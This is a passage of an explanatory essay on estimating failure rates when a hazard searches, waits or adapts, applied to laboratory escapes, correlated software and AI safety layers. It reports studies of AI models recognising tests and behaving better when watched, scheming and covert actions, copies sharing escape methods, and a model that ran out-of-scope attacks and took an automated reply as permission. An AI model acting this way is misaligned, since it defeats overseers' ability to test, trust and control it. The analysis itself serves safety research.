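Searching systematically only halves the number of tries. Speed and information matter far more. A laboratory filter faces demands at the pace of the laboratory's work, but a computer program looking for a flaw can set its own pace. If each clue rules out half the remaining conditions, 14 clues are enough to pick out one condition in 10,000. Wrong information can lengthen the search as much as good information shortens it, because a hazard that tries the most promising-looking conditions first may reach the flaw last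 if it ranks them badly.

An attacker also learns from failed tries. Littlewood and colleagues consider an attacker who tries passwords at random but never repeats one. If there are n passwords and m have failed, the next has a 1/(n − m) chance of working. With 10,000 passwords, that chance rises from 1 in 10,000 at the start to 1 in 1,000 after 9,000 failures. The attacker could therefore sell her list of failed passwords to someone else, who would need fewer tries. If demands are random, each has the same 1 in 10,000 chance however many came before. An accident analyst would count 9,000 demands without a failure as evidence that the barrier is sound. But if the demands came from a search like the attacker's, and the flaw exists, the search has already ruled out nine-tenths of the places it could be.

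Random demands may miss a flaw that a deliberate search would find. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. If those runs had been independent random demands, the limit of 3/n used earlier for Fouchier's viruses would put the failure rate below about 0.6 in a million. That limit could be correct for ordinary videos and still give no protection against someone searching for an input that triggers the flaw. The account comes from the company that sells the model, and one example does not show how often such searches succeed.

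### Choosing the moment

When a barrier's faults are random, a hazard gains little by choosing the input, because the barrier is about equally likely to fail under any condition, but the hazard can gain a great deal by choosing when to act.

Suppose a hazard must pass three barriers, each of which is down 1% of the time in lapses that average one hour. The barriers fail and recover independently. The lengths of the lapses, and of the working periods between them, follow exponential distributions, so how long a lapse has lasted doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. If a hazard arrives at a random moment, the probability that all three barriers are down is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With one arrival a day, a hazard would get through about once in 2,700 years.

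A hazard that watches the barriers and can act at once needs only one joint lapse, when all three barriers are down together. The barriers are in this state a millionth of the time, or 32 seconds a year on average. Each barrier takes an hour on average to recover, and a joint lapse ends when the first of the three recovers, so it lasts 20 minutes on average. Joint lapses therefore occur about 0.026 times a year, or once every 38 years.

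The watching hazard gets through 72 times as often as the one that arrives once a day, even though each barrier is still down 1% of the time, independently of the others. A random arrival still has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. Any distributions with the same averages as the exponential ones would also give the figure of 38 years, but the choice of distribution matters if the hazard needs time to get through. With exponential distributions, about 5% of joint lapses last longer than an hour, so a hazard that needs an hour would wait about 760 years for a long enough one.

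Multiplying the three probabilities also assumes that all three barriers must be down at the same time. A hazard that can wait unnoticed between barriers needs only one lapse at each in turn, just as a burglar might enter through an open garden gate on Monday and hide in the shed until someone leaves the back door unlocked. The average wait at each barrier is about 98 hours, so the hazard gets through all three in about 12 days on average.

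### When searching gains little

A hazard that searches for a flaw may fail because no flaw exists. Littlewood and colleagues, who propose measuring security by an attacker's effort instead of by time, allow for a chance that even unlimited effort will not produce a breach. If there is a 30% chance that one of the 10,000 conditions triggers a failure, a search of all of them has a 30% chance of success. Once the hazard has tried half of them without causing a failure, the chance that the flaw exists has fallen to about 18%, and the hazard may reasonably give up.

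For AI systems, the defender will rarely be able to show that no flaw exists. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a capable system has effectively unlimited possible inputs and outputs, so no finite set of tests can establish its probability of failure. The hazard cannot search every possibility either, but it needs to find only one flaw.

A hazard also gains little from searching when it has few tries. A four-digit bank card code has 10,000 possibilities, and many cash machines keep the card after three wrong guesses. A thief who knows nothing about the owner has a 0.03% chance of guessing the code, and being systematic hardly improves his odds. If he knows the code is a birthday, he has at most 366 candidates, but his chance is still only about 0.8%.

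Detection can be even more effective. Suppose that each failed try has a chance d of setting off an alarm that ends the search. A systematic search of N conditions containing one flaw then succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − d)^N) / (N × d).

With 10,000 conditions and no alarm, the search is certain to succeed. An alarm that catches one failed try in a thousand cuts the search's chance of success to 10%, and one that catches one in a hundred cuts it to 1%. Even a rather poor alarm therefore gives good protection against a hazard that needs thousands of tries, though it gives none against a hazard that has read the design and succeeds on its first try.

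The alarm must also stop everyone who is searching. If it stops only the searcher who set it off, at least one member of a group of several hundred will still almost certainly get through, even if each has only a 1% chance, as with the 1,000 agents in the earlier example. An alarm on the real barrier also can't detect practice on a copy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic on the search that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. OpenBSD's code is public, so anyone can search a private copy without alerting the people who run the system.

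A failure rate can sometimes stay steady even when every attacker is strategic. Littlewood and colleagues describe a system that faces many attackers in succession, each of whom makes a small effort and moves on. Its owner may see breaches arrive at a roughly constant rate for a given total effort, much as an insurer sees burglaries across a city. A constant rate is a better approximation for a website that attracts thousands of casual intruders than for a laboratory with one determined insider. It also depends on the attackers learning little from one another.

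## Independence between barriers and between laboratories

If two failures A and B are independent, then P(A | B) = P(A), meaning that A is no more or less likely once B has happened. The probability of both is then P(A) × P(B). Fouchier relied on this property when he multiplied his factors for cabinets, vaccines and drugs, as did Klotz and Sylvester when they multiplied 0.998 by itself a hundred times.

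Independence often fails even when the hazard is passive. Two exhaust fans in the same building stop together in a power cut. If the same technician fits two seals badly, both may leak.

### Shared causes

A common-cause failure is the failure of several barriers from one shared cause. Nuclear engineers commonly estimate its probability with the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) calls the default model in standards such as IEC 61508. The model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable every component in its group. Beta (β) is the fraction that disable the whole group. If each of two components fails with probability p, then

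P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose that each of two components fails with probability p = 0.001 per demand, and that a tenth of failures are shared. Shared failures then contribute 0.0001 to the probability that both fail, and independent failures contribute less than 0.000001, so the two components fail together about once in 10,000 demands. If all failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million demands. Adding a third component of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. As *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out, even a small common cause can dominate once independent failures are rare.

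Typical beta factors are 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher for components that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. US nuclear plants have enough failure records for more specific estimates. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of the beta factor, the fraction of failure events that disable a given number of components. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1.1% of failure events disable both. The figure is 1.5% for failures caused by design errors, 1.9% for those caused by human errors and 3.5% for those with environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperature.

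Recorded common-cause events at these plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that this decline makes future estimates harder. Their database counts only events within a single reactor unit, so it can't yet be used to estimate how often equipment in neighbouring units fails together. The shortage of data is much worse in pathogen research, where four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are far too few to estimate a shared fraction.

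### Twenty-seven programs

It is reasonable to start by assuming that hardware components wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this assumption does not carry over to software, whose failures come from design faults. Some engineers hoped to get independence through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the majority answer is used. If each of three programs failed once in 1,000 cases, independently of the others, two or more would fail on the same case only about three times in a million.

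The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

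The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The students had often made similar mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs, and every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

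Programs can fail together even if they contain no common mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had published a theory of this in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Then

P(two versions both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence requires zero variance, meaning that every input is equally hard. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, while the other 1% cause half of all versions to fail. Each version then fails 0.5% of the time. Two versions fail together 0.25% of the time, which is 100 times the rate expected under independence, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

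Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had championed N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They blamed casual programming, inadequate testing and a problem too small to allow real variety, and said that UCLA's experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes caused failures on the same input. They also cited work by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. This makes sense if testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

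The reply is angry and written by interested parties, but independent work supports it. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs and also rejected independence. Students at four universities had developed the programs by a method close to UCLA's.

Writing several versions still helped. In the original experiment, single programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average and systems of three programs in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. NASA's systems of three failed about 30 times less often than its single programs. But if failures had been independent, Knight and Leveson's systems of three would have failed roughly 600 times less often. The gap matters most when the target is around one failure in a billion hours, as for critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software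 Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level.

### Barriers in a row and laboratories side by side

Dependence has opposite effects on a row of barriers and on a group of laboratories. Nothing escapes through a row of barriers unless all of them fail. If three barriers each fail 1% of the time, all three fail once in a million demands if they are independent, and once in a hundred if they always fail together. Positive correlation, meaning a tendency to fail together, therefore makes an escape more likely.

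With many laboratories, an escape occurs if any one of them fails. The table shows 100 laboratories operating for one year, each with a 0.2% chance of an escape.

| How the laboratories fail | Chance of at least one escape | Average number of escapes when any occur | Expected number of escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| In ten groups of ten, with each group failing as one | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
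| All together | 0.2% | 100 | 0.2 |

Positive correlation between laboratories makes it less likely that anything escapes, but it concentrates the escapes in fewer years. The expected number of escapes stays at 0.2. So if failures tend to occur together, Fouchier underestimates the risk by multiplying the effects of precautions, while Klotz and Sylvester overestimate the chance of at least one escape by compounding the risk across laboratories.

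Accidents at different laboratories can share a cause. In 2015 the US Defense Department found that its laboratory at Dugway in Utah had for years been sending live anthrax to dozens of other laboratories, where staff thought the spores were dead. The recipients may have had unrelated procedures of their own, but they all depended on Dugway's method of killing spores.

Whether simultaneous escapes are worse than separate ones depends on the harm. Suppose each escape has an independent 10% chance of starting a pandemic. The chance of at least one pandemic is 2% if the 100 laboratories fail independently and 0.2% if they all fail together. If one pandemic is about as bad as several starting at once, it is better for the laboratories to fail together. Failing together may be worse if health workers can contain the disease in one city but not in a hundred at once.

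### Looking for the shared weakness

A strategic hazard can make barriers fail together even when their ordinary failures are independent. Suppose two barriers face the same 10,000 equally likely conditions. Each fails under 100 of them, or 1%, and exactly one condition defeats both. A random demand has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both barriers, which is the 0.01 × 0.01 that independence predicts. An engineer who tested the barriers with random demands would find no correlation. But a hazard that discovers the shared condition and can produce it at will gets past both barriers every time.

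A beta factor depends on which failures the hazard causes as well as on what the barriers share, so a value estimated from accident records doesn't carry over to a strategic hazard. The records may contain no case of three locks failing together, because accidents don't involve stealing the master key, but a thief may try to steal it first.

If the barriers in the same example were diverse enough that no condition appeared on both lists, no single condition could defeat both, however cleverly the hazard searched. The pair would also be safer against random demands than independence predicts. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power supplies. A temperature sensor and a pressure sensor on separate power supplies are less likely to miss the same event than two temperature sensors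 from one factory.

### Passing barriers one at a time

Even barriers with no shared weaknesses give much less protection if the hazard can defeat them one at a time. Suppose again that there are three barriers, and that each try at one has an independent 1% chance of success. The hazard needs a million tries on average if it must defeat all three on the same try, but only about 300 if it keeps its progress, because each barrier then takes about 100.

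Getting past n barriers that each fail with probability p takes an average of 1/pⁿ tries if all of them must fail on the same try, and n/p tries if each barrier stays defeated once it has failed. Adding a barrier that fails 1% of the time multiplies the average by 100 in the first case but only adds 100 tries in the second, even though the failures are independent in both.

Progress past a barrier can last, as when a copied key keeps working until someone changes the lock. Passive hazards can keep progress too. Contaminated liquid, for instance, can leak through one seal and stay there until the next seal fails. But the liquid can't make 100 attempts on the next seal in an hour, as a strategic hazard might.

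The defender can recover most of the lost protection by making each failure set the hazard back. If every failed try returns the hazard to the first barrier, it needs an average of 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000, or about 1.01 million, tries at individual barriers. A building with three locked doors gets this benefit if a guard responds to a failed attempt at the third door by removing the intruder and changing all the locks. If nobody notices the attempt, the intruder needs only about three times as many tries to get through three doors as to get through one.

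### Copies that share what they find

If a company runs 100 copies of an AI model in 100 separate systems, the chances of an escape are less independent than they would be across 100 laboratories. The copies have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so an input that defeats one may well defeat the rest. Copies can still behave differently, because models choose their words partly at random. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, copies share their bias but not all of their variance.

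This limits how much evidence many copies provide. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from survey sampling to calculate how many independent auditors a group of n is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two auditors' misses. The same formula applies to copies on trial. If the correlation between their failures is only 0.1, watching 1,000 copies for a year is worth about as much as watching ten independent systems. If it is 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two.

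The risk is greater when copies share their findings. Suppose that each of 100 copies has an independent 0.2% chance of finding a way out in a year, and that any copy that succeeds tells the others, who can all use the same method. The chance that at least one copy gets out is still 18%, but if one does, all 100 follow, so the expected number of escapes rises from 0.2 to 18. Each copy's chance of escaping rises from 0.2% to 18%, because it now depends on what the other 99 discover. A first escape is as likely as it would be with independent laboratories, but it leads to mass failure, as a common cause would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked somewhat like this, since far more of the agents on the message board joined in after one had confirmed a way through.

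Using copies to check one another runs into the same problem. Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again. But if the same model writes all the versions, they have more in common than the programs written by Knight and Leveson's 27 students. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat this as a beta-factor problem. Suppose an AI system and a checker built on the same model each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of each one's misses are shared. At least 9% of faults then get past both, and adding more checkers of the same kind cannot reduce this. Using one checker built on a different model instead would reduce it to 1%, if that checker also missed 10% and its misses were independent.

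Ghanem and Al-Bander assume the 90% in their calculations, and nobody has measured it. They also warn that reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same hard cases, so 1% is optimistic. They cite a test in which nine language models from seven families, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. By their formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between models that were mostly unrelated. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that different models can also fail together if they rely on the same faulty evidence, such as a corrupted search index.

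### Ten layers of AI safety

AI developers often describe their safety measures as defence in depth, meaning several layers that each have a chance to stop a failure. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how much these layers tend to fail together. With ten layers that each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, the same as for a single layer.

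If the beta factor is 1%, meaning that 1% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, the probability that all ten fail together rises to about one in 1,000. A hazard that could try the layers one at a time, keeping its progress after each success, would get through all ten in about 100 tries on average, even if the layers failed independently.

To see which end of this range is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. Most are ways of training it:

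- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another model's ratings.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- Debate has two systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the results.
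- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail.

| Condition | Techniques that it could make fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate is uncertain |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; possibly Scientist AI |
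| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification; Scientist AI is uncertain |
| Narrow training, for example on insecure code, causes broad bad behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
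| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Lessons from training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three easiest techniques to implement, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, have almost the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to all three relying on the same sequence of training steps and on the assumption that judging is easier than doing. A developer that combined them would therefore get much less protection than from three independent layers. Unlike the other weaknesses, faked good behaviour and collusion involve a model that adapts strategically to the barriers against it. A model that can tell when it is in training could defeat several techniques with a single strategy.

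Dung and Mai describe the comparison as "highly exploratory and uncertain". They based it on their reading of the literature, not on tests of the techniques together. They count a condition if it gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, so the comparison doesn't show how often two techniques would fail together, or where the chance of ten layers all failing would lie between one in ten billion and one in ten. They describe iterated amplification inconsistently, in one place as open to deception and in another as free of the weaknesses of the cheap techniques. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail under different conditions from training methods.

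Despite these results, they favour defence in depth, because they doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. They see particular promise in combining debate with representation engineering. A model that is faking good behaviour could fool representation engineering, but debate may expose it. Representation engineering, unlike debate, does not depend on judging a task being easier than doing it. Both remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that the two techniques are compatible.

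They also recommend that researchers often choose a technique with different weaknesses over one that fails less often. For example, if an existing barrier fails once in 100 demands, a second might fail once in 1,000, with all of its failures occurring when the first has also failed. Both barriers then fail together once in 1,000 demands. If the second barrier instead failed once in 20 demands, but independently of the first, both would fail together once in 2,000.

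The more reliable second barrier lets through one in ten of the demands that have got past the first. If that figure still holds against a strategic hazard, the less reliable barrier is the better choice only if it stops more than nine in ten tries by a hazard that has already got past the first. Such a hazard may be more capable than most, and it may have learned something while getting past the first barrier. Repeated tries would weaken the protection further, since a hazard with a one in 20 chance on each try would need only about 20 tries on average to get past the second barrier.

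## Steady rates when the hazard learns, waits or changes

A hazard with a one in 20 chance of occurring on each try takes about 20 tries on average only if that chance stays the same, a condition called stationarity. Klotz and Sylvester assumed stationarity when they applied the infection rate from 2004 to 2010 to the following decade of research. A company also assumes it when it tests an AI model before release and expects the same failure rate afterwards.

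Test results carry over only if the tested and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any pattern of results. Suppose a system goes through 3,000 tests and then one real use, and exactly one of these 3,001 cases is a failure. If the cases are exchangeable, the failure is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is the real use is 1 in 3,001.

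The chance of 3,000 clean tests followed by a failure in the first real use is therefore at most 1 in 3,001, whatever the failure rate. The 3,001 patterns with a single failure are equally likely and mutually exclusive, so each has a probability of at most 1/3,001.

This limit does not hold for a thief who steals only when nobody is watching, because the thief's supervised and unsupervised shifts are not draws from the same pool. If there is a 10% chance that an employee is such a thief, there is a 10% chance of 3,000 supervised shifts without a theft and then a theft on the first unsupervised one, which is about 300 times the limit.

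### Three thousand clean tests

The limit of 3/n that applied to Fouchier's viruses is known as the rule of three. It is a 95% upper bound, the failure rate p at which the chance of n clean trials falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. A system with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

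Even when the rule works, it may not be very reassuring. If the public gives the system a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day.

The rule breaks down if the system can tell a trial from real use. Suppose that analysts see a 10% chance that a system misbehaves only when unobserved, and a 90% chance that it never misbehaves. Either kind of system would pass all 3,000 tests. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the first kind is now

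(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1,

exactly what it was before. Three million clean tests would not change it either. The 10% is only an illustration, but these tests would leave any other starting figure where it was too.

Now suppose that the misbehaving kind slips up in one test in 1,000. Its chance of passing 3,000 tests is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55%.

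The same clean record is now strong evidence. The table shows how much depends on the rate of slips.

| How often a misbehaving system slips in tests | Probability that the system is of this kind after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to cut the probability to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | No number is enough |
| Once in 100,000 | 9.7% | 240,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 7.6% | 24,000 |
| Once in 1,000 | 0.55% | 2,400 |

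Slips happen when the system mistakes a test for real use. Let r be the share of tests that it recognises, and suppose that it behaves perfectly in those. If it misbehaves at a rate q everywhere else, it slips in a share (1 − r) × q of tests. So n tests are worth only n × (1 − r) tests that the system doesn't recognise, and the upper bound on its misbehaviour in real use rises from 3/n to

3 / (n × (1 − r)).

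A test is informative only if the system cannot tell it from real use, so with 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.2% if the system recognises half of them, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%.

A patient hazard can pass all 3,000 tests without being able to tell accurately which situations are tests. It can behave well whenever it suspects a test even slightly, and misbehave only when it is sure that nobody is watching. It will miss many opportunities this way, but that matters little if it needs only one.

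### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model his team saw do this unprompted. It mentioned a test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In Apollo's work with OpenAI, published in September 2025, the rate for the model being trained rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Apollo later reported that reasoning of this kind had increased in o3 and newer OpenAI models during training meant to make them more capable. If so, a developer can unintentionally produce a model that recognises tests.

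The same collaboration shows why this makes test results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the two companies trained models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. After this training, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results.

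The warning was justified. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the researchers also added or removed reasoning about being tested, and found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the test. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from better behaviour and some from better recognition of tests.

Counting how often a model mentions a test may understate how often it recognises one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from real use, random guessing would identify the test half the time. At the best layer, the probes were right more than 70% of the time for every model. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between tests and real use, but not that the difference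 affects their behaviour.

If models always behaved better in tests, analysts could treat a test result as a lower limit on misbehaviour. The newest evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion. But the danger may also be easiest to see in the episodes that look most like tests, which would produce the same gap.

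Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They work at OpenAI and could compare a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models stated that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

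The results depended on what the models thought the test was for. Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being tested, it made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results a long way in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

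A smaller experiment suggests that the newest models may react more strongly. For the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On a different task, which had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the pattern is what one would expect of a hazard that behaves differently when observed.

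Not every study finds an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of test recognition from UK government researchers and others, notes that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences, which would make the test overstate its bad behaviour.

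So there is no standard correction for turning a test result into a rate for real use. The formula with r applies only if recognised tests provide no information. If r is the share of tests that each of the six OpenAI models stated it recognised, 3,000 clean tests would count as about 490 to 1,290, and the upper bound on the rate would be between 0.23% and 0.6%. These bounds would be higher if the models also recognised tests without stating it. They would be too pessimistic for a model that misbehaves more in tests than in use.

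Better tests help, but their value may not last. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warned that the next generation of models may easily see through a setting that looked realistic to the previous generation. A developer that runs the same 3,000 tests on each new model may therefore get a cleaner record each time partly because r has risen.

### Two models in three sets of tests

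In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model a security task with a defined scope inside a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

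AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the figures show what the models tried to do without them. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the scope explicit, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

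AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of the results. Astra may have attacked because it had detected that no real software was at risk, or it may equally have held back because it had detected the test. AISI thought it possible that the model would try the same thing outside a simulation, and agents in AISI's 122-run comparison of two test networks had already acted against real people and organisations.

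OpenAI's tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. Unlike AISI, OpenAI sells the model, but both sets of results could be correct because the two organisations tested under different conditions.

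In July 2026 AISI published a third figure for Sol, as part of the rates of cheating in its cyber evaluations, which set models a hacking task and rules about how to complete it. The Decoder lists the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Across the three sets of tests, Sol has broken limits at rates of 6.3%, 12.6% and 48%. Part of the difficulty is that the tests counted different kinds of violation, so there is no single rate of "going out of bounds".

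### Fraudsters and penalty takers

The July rates could also support the opposite conclusion, that strategic behaviour has steady frequencies and analysts just need to collect more of them. Five models from two companies all had rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, and the differences among the three OpenAI models were small enough to be due to chance.

Crime offers better evidence that rates can stay steady when the hazard adapts. Payment fraudsters choose their victims, study the banks' defences and drop methods that stop working. Yet UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, put total losses to payment fraud at £1.17 billion in both 2023 and 2024, so the 2023 total would have predicted the 2024 total almost exactly.

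By contrast, the failure rate of a passive hazard can be unsteady, so whether a hazard is strategic does not determine whether its rate is steady. Prisons in England and Wales sometimes release people by mistake, usually through a clerical error that the prisoner did nothing to cause. The Ministry of Justice counted 115 such releases in the year to March 2024 and 262 the following year, when an early-release scheme had made the paperwork more complicated.

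Game theory explains how deliberate choices can produce a steady rate. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks from professional football. The ball travels so fast that the goalkeeper has to pick a side at about the moment the kicker does. Most players kick harder and more accurately to their natural side, which is the left for a right-footed player. The table shows how often the kickers scored.

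| | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

A player who always kicked to his natural side would soon face goalkeepers who always dived there, and would score 69.9% of the time. He does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. The best probability k of kicking to the weaker side is the one that leaves the goalkeeper nothing to gain from favouring either side:

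58.3k + 92.9(1 − k) = 95.0k + 69.9(1 − k), so k ≈ 0.385.

By the same reasoning, the goalkeeper should dive to the weaker side 42.0% of the time. If both play this way, the kicker scores about 80% of the time. Palacios-Huerta found that kickers actually chose the weaker side 40.0% of the time and goalkeepers 42.3%. Individual players also switched sides as if at random, so their past kicks did not help predict the next one. Although each kick was a deliberate attempt to beat an opponent, the overall frequency was steady enough to forecast to within two percentage points.

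But the rate depends on the barrier. Suppose goalkeepers got better at saving shots to the natural side, so that kickers scored only 60% of the time when both went there. The equation then gives k ≈ 0.47, so kickers would send about 47% of their shots to their weaker side, up from 38.5%. An analyst who assumed that the old rate would persist after the defence changed would be wrong.

The fraud figures shifted in a similar way between 2023 and 2024. Cases in which criminals tricked people into sending money themselves fell by 20%, while cases of fraud with stolen card details, mostly online, rose by 22%. The total loss stayed level because one kind of fraud replaced another. Forecasting either kind from its own history would have been a mistake.

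### What makes a strategic rate usable

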